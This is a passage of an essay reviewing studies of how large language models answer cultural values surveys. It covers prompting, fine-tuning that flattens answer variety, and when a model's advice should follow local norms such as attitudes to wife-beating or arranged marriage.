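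Models may also recognise what a questionnaire is about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares a model's questionnaire scores with the probabilities it gives to different replies to everyday queries, and finds that the two methods rank the same model's values quite differently. The paper attributes this to questionnaire items making their subject obvious, so that models give the approved answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using the human name for a trait only if tests have shown that the measure is equivalent in models and people. Without such tests, a developer following this rule could report that a model's answers resemble those of Jordanians, but not that the model has Jordanian values.

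*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Yan Tao and colleagues, is the best-known study of models' survey answers. They tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, using the cultural map described earlier, which covers 107 countries and territories. When the prompt described the respondent only as an average human being, all five gave answers like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's distance on the map was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

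The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, which they call cultural prompting. This improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries with GPT-4 and its two successors. For GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. (A later paper, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), describes the Western bias as holding whatever culture the prompt names, but the result for Jordan contradicts this.)

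Cultural prompting moved GPT-4o away from Finland, to a distance of 2.43. Some increase was likely because the model started so close that almost any change would move it further away. But it ended up as far from Finland as it had been from the average country without prompting, so it evidently predicted Finns' answers poorly. The map also uses scales from the family that failed the invariance tests, which affects comparisons between countries, such as whether a model matches Finns better than Jordanians, more than it affects one country's distance from a model.

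### Three assumptions behind survey tests

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions that such studies make: that a model's answers are stable, that matching a culture on some topics predicts matching it on others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and averaged three runs of each query.

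**Stability.** The researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four graded answers and data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. So the format could matter more than the differences the test was supposed to measure. The researchers didn't test these changes on people, so the study doesn't show how much less people's answers would have shifted.

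A second experiment tested for preferences that the models did not state outright. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then judged the letters under conditions that varied by format (comparing two letters or rating each alone), scale (four, five or six steps), role (hiring manager, applicant or career coach) and whether the models gave reasons first. An asterisk marks effects that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

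| Dimension | Compare or rate alone | Steps in scale | Role | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

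Thirteen of the 24 effects pass that threshold. Their sizes are hard to interpret, because the formula for the two-way comparisons multiplies each average by its share of the ratings before subtracting. Some of the changes are also not trivial, since an applicant and a hiring manager could reasonably want different things from a letter, and people's judgements too change when they compare options side by side.

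Each model answered a 24-question survey as people from 13 countries, for 65 countries in all. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. They measured agreement between groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means matching only by chance. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more.

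The human data showed much the same pattern, so the pattern is a reason for caution about extrapolating from short surveys, not a fault specific to models. Because each model covered different countries, differences between the models may also have affected the groupings. A more direct test would check whether a model matches the same countries well on religion and on work.

**Steerability.** The researchers asked the models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. With an instruction adapted from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. With a prompt that a program had optimised using half of the human answers, the ratio was 1.94. Even then, a country's answers were usually closer to another country's than to those of a model answering as its people.

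A model has to choose one of four options, while a national average can fall between them, but this difference can't explain a ratio of 1.94. Rounding an average to the nearest option changes it by only about 0.1 per question, less than the benchmark of 0.114 between countries. The figure of 6.14 looks too large to be a failure of steering alone. If countries differ by about 0.114 per question, a ratio of 6.14 would put the models about 0.7 away from people on a scale of length 1, whereas random guessing would be off by about 0.4. The ratio for the optimised prompt is therefore safer to use.

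Khan and colleagues also showed that the choice of answer options can create a finding. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality when it must choose between two groups. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, the model favoured some countries if it had four options and no neutral one, but chose "no preference" every time if they added a neutral fifth option. Training may have taught the model to give the neutral answer, and the forced answer may be close to arbitrary. Neither format alone can show how the model would treat people of different nationalities in a real task.

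### Tests from 2026

Newer models still respond strongly to how a question is framed. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, 2026) gave four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured how much closer each prompt brought a model's answer to the national distribution than the plain English question did. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative result means the answer moved away.

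| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question in a local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from there would answer" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking in another language hardly helped, and asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, this closed about a fifth of the original gap of 0.343. The actual improvement may be larger, because the test compares a model's single answer with a country's whole distribution of answers. If a country splits evenly on a yes/no question, no single answer can get closer than 0.5. Gemini's score leaves out the 21% of questions for which it gave no usable answer.

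Comparisons between models seem more stable than their scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and counted how often each model chose the one at a given end of a value scale. Changing the topic or the role could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept much the same order. Their order was also similar across two languages and two randomness settings, which the researchers tested on 11 of the models.

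So a claim that one model leans more secular than another may hold up even when a claim that a model is "60% secular" does not. But a stable ranking of models doesn't show that the test predicts their behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite another test in which models' questionnaire answers had a median correlation of only 0.04 with their free-text responses to situations.

### Training on survey answers

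Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so developers have also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned models on World Values Survey data from 12 countries. Each example combined a roughly 60-word description of a respondent, a question and that person's real answer. Ziaei trained the models on 15 questions and tested them on six others.

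Ziaei measured how often a model gave the respondent's exact answer and how much of the spread in people's answers it kept. The second measure is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 is ideal.

| Model or rule | Exact answers | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 |
| Most common answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 |
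| Llama 3.1 70B, before any further training | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3, the same model trained to follow instructions | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences as well | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the survey | 53.0% | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning made both models' answers more accurate and less varied. Most of the larger model's loss of spread had already happened when its developers trained it to follow instructions. The survey training reduced the spread further, and more in some countries than in others. The fine-tuned Tulu kept between 70% and 87% of the spread in the five Western countries, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria.

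Rewarding a model for exact answers encourages it to give less varied answers than people do. If 60% of a group answers 1 and 40% answers 5, a model that always answers 1 is right 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the split at random is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A short description of a person also leaves out much of what shapes an opinion, so even the best single guesses will vary less than people's answers. But Ziaei estimates that the best guesses from these descriptions would still keep about 31% of the spread on average. The model's answers for the three African countries kept less than that, so it was losing variation that the descriptions could have supported.

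Making the model's choices more random had almost no effect. Ziaei also asked GPT-4o to state a distribution of answers and then drew from it. This restored variation in answers on the one question where it had vanished, but accuracy fell by 12 points.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss between countries. They fine-tuned six small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on survey answers from 14 countries. The models' match with people rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. They measured diversity as the average difference between answers given for people from different countries. It was 37.9 for real respondents and 17.5 to 31.2 for the original models, but below 11 for all the fine-tuned ones.

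The models sometimes settled on a minority answer. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "not very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is a safe middle position. But always answering "somewhat" would have done better on their own score, which gives partial credit for near misses.

Adding more detailed material to survey answers may help. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on World Values Survey answers alone separated cultures poorly, weakened performance on other tasks and made models forget facts. Adding situational norms from NormAd kept the cultures more distinct, probably because a rule about gifts in one country contains details that an average on a ten-point scale doesn't. But these rules are labelled by country and don't record who disagrees, so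 adding them could sharpen the differences between countries while hiding those among people in the same country.

Another method adjusts a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that values are entangled inside the models, which limits how far a developer can change one value without affecting others.

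### From a group's norm to a model's behaviour

Training a model to match a population often rests on an argument that developers leave unstated:

1. Most members of a group hold norm N.
2. This user belongs to the group, and N covers the user's situation.
3. A model should follow the norms that most of its users' group hold.
4. So the model should follow N for this user.

An average may seem to support the first premise when the underlying data do not. One of Ziaei's test questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Kenya's average was 3.44, the highest Ziaei reports, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Most Kenyan respondents must still have chosen answers in the disapproving half of the scale, because the average would have been 3.45 if just 49% had answered 6 and everyone else had answered 1. The average therefore doesn't justify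 a developer in concluding that Kenyans tolerate wife-beating. The answers are also personal judgements, not reports of a norm, as with the survey's question on premarital sex.

The second premise is least likely to hold for the people most likely to ask. Suppose 70% of people in a country think adult children should marry whom their parents choose, and 30% disagree. If those who disagree are three times as likely to ask a chatbot about it, they make up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the people asking. A model that assumes each user holds their country's majority view would be wrong about most of the people asking. Someone who mentions being from Egypt may want an answer that fits Egyptian culture, or may only be explaining which laws apply.

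The third premise is a moral claim, and no survey can establish it. It is also ambiguous, because a model could "follow" a norm by explaining it, helping a user comply with it, or using it to judge what the user or somebody else should do. A model can explain what people wear to a funeral in Seoul without endorsing the custom, but if it ranks job applicants by how deferential they sound, it applies a norm to people who never agreed to it.

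On the wife-beating question, the fine-tuned Tulu and GPT-4o both answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. That is the correct advice for a man who asks whether he may hit his wife, but it is a serious error as a forecast of what the respondents said, and a researcher who relied on it would miss a real problem in several countries. A developer who trains a model to match the survey more closely, without separating forecasting from advising, could improve the model's forecasts and make its advice worse.

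### Adapting to local norms and setting limits

Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models leaned towards the values of particular countries without being prompted to, so a model isn't neutral just because it hasn't been adapted to a culture. They warn that people who write emails with a model's help may express more trust, or more support for gender equality, than they intend, and so may seem out of place at work. They also cite evidence that writing with a model can shift the writer's own opinions. Didenko and colleagues raise similar concerns about hiring and customer service, where a model can be fluent in a language and still be wrong about what people expect.

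These reasons are most persuasive for conventions such as forms of address, gift-giving and table manners. Such a rule is useful largely because everyone follows it, and an outsider rarely has grounds to prefer another. A model gives a visitor to Indonesia bad advice if it recommends opening a present immediately because that is polite in America.

The first argument for limiting adaptation to local values is that norms can harm people who didn't choose them, such as a beaten wife or a daughter whose family has picked her husband. A national average counts the people who benefit and the people who are harmed equally, without distinguishing between them. Adaptation can also strengthen a majority, since a model that repeats the usual view to everyone gives dissenters less chance to discover that others share their doubts. Didenko and colleagues note that state-funded projects and national regulations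 increasingly require developers to align models with local norms, and a government could use such a rule to present its own preferences as those of the people.

Limits can be parochial too, so Rudnev's complaint about applying one culture's concepts to others without testing them also applies to a developer in California who treats every unfamiliar family custom as oppression. A limit is easier to defend if its reason would make sense to people who live with the norm. "She gets hurt and did not agree to it" is such a reason, unlike "People in our country don't do this", and the Kenyan figures suggest that many people in Kenya already accept it.

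The hard cases are norms that fall between manners and violence, such as obedience to parents, which can give a young person security but also keep them from a marriage or career they wanted. If a user asks about such a norm, the model can describe what relatives are likely to expect, how divided opinion is and what tends to happen to people who refuse, and then help with whichever course the user chooses. The model needs good data on local norms to do this, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

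Developers can likewise separate describing a country's views from giving advice in training and tests. Survey answers are a suitable target for prompts that ask what people in a country would say. That framing also worked best for most of the models Wedgwood and colleagues tested. Advice needs its own examples and score, with reviewers from the country who include people the norm disadvantages.
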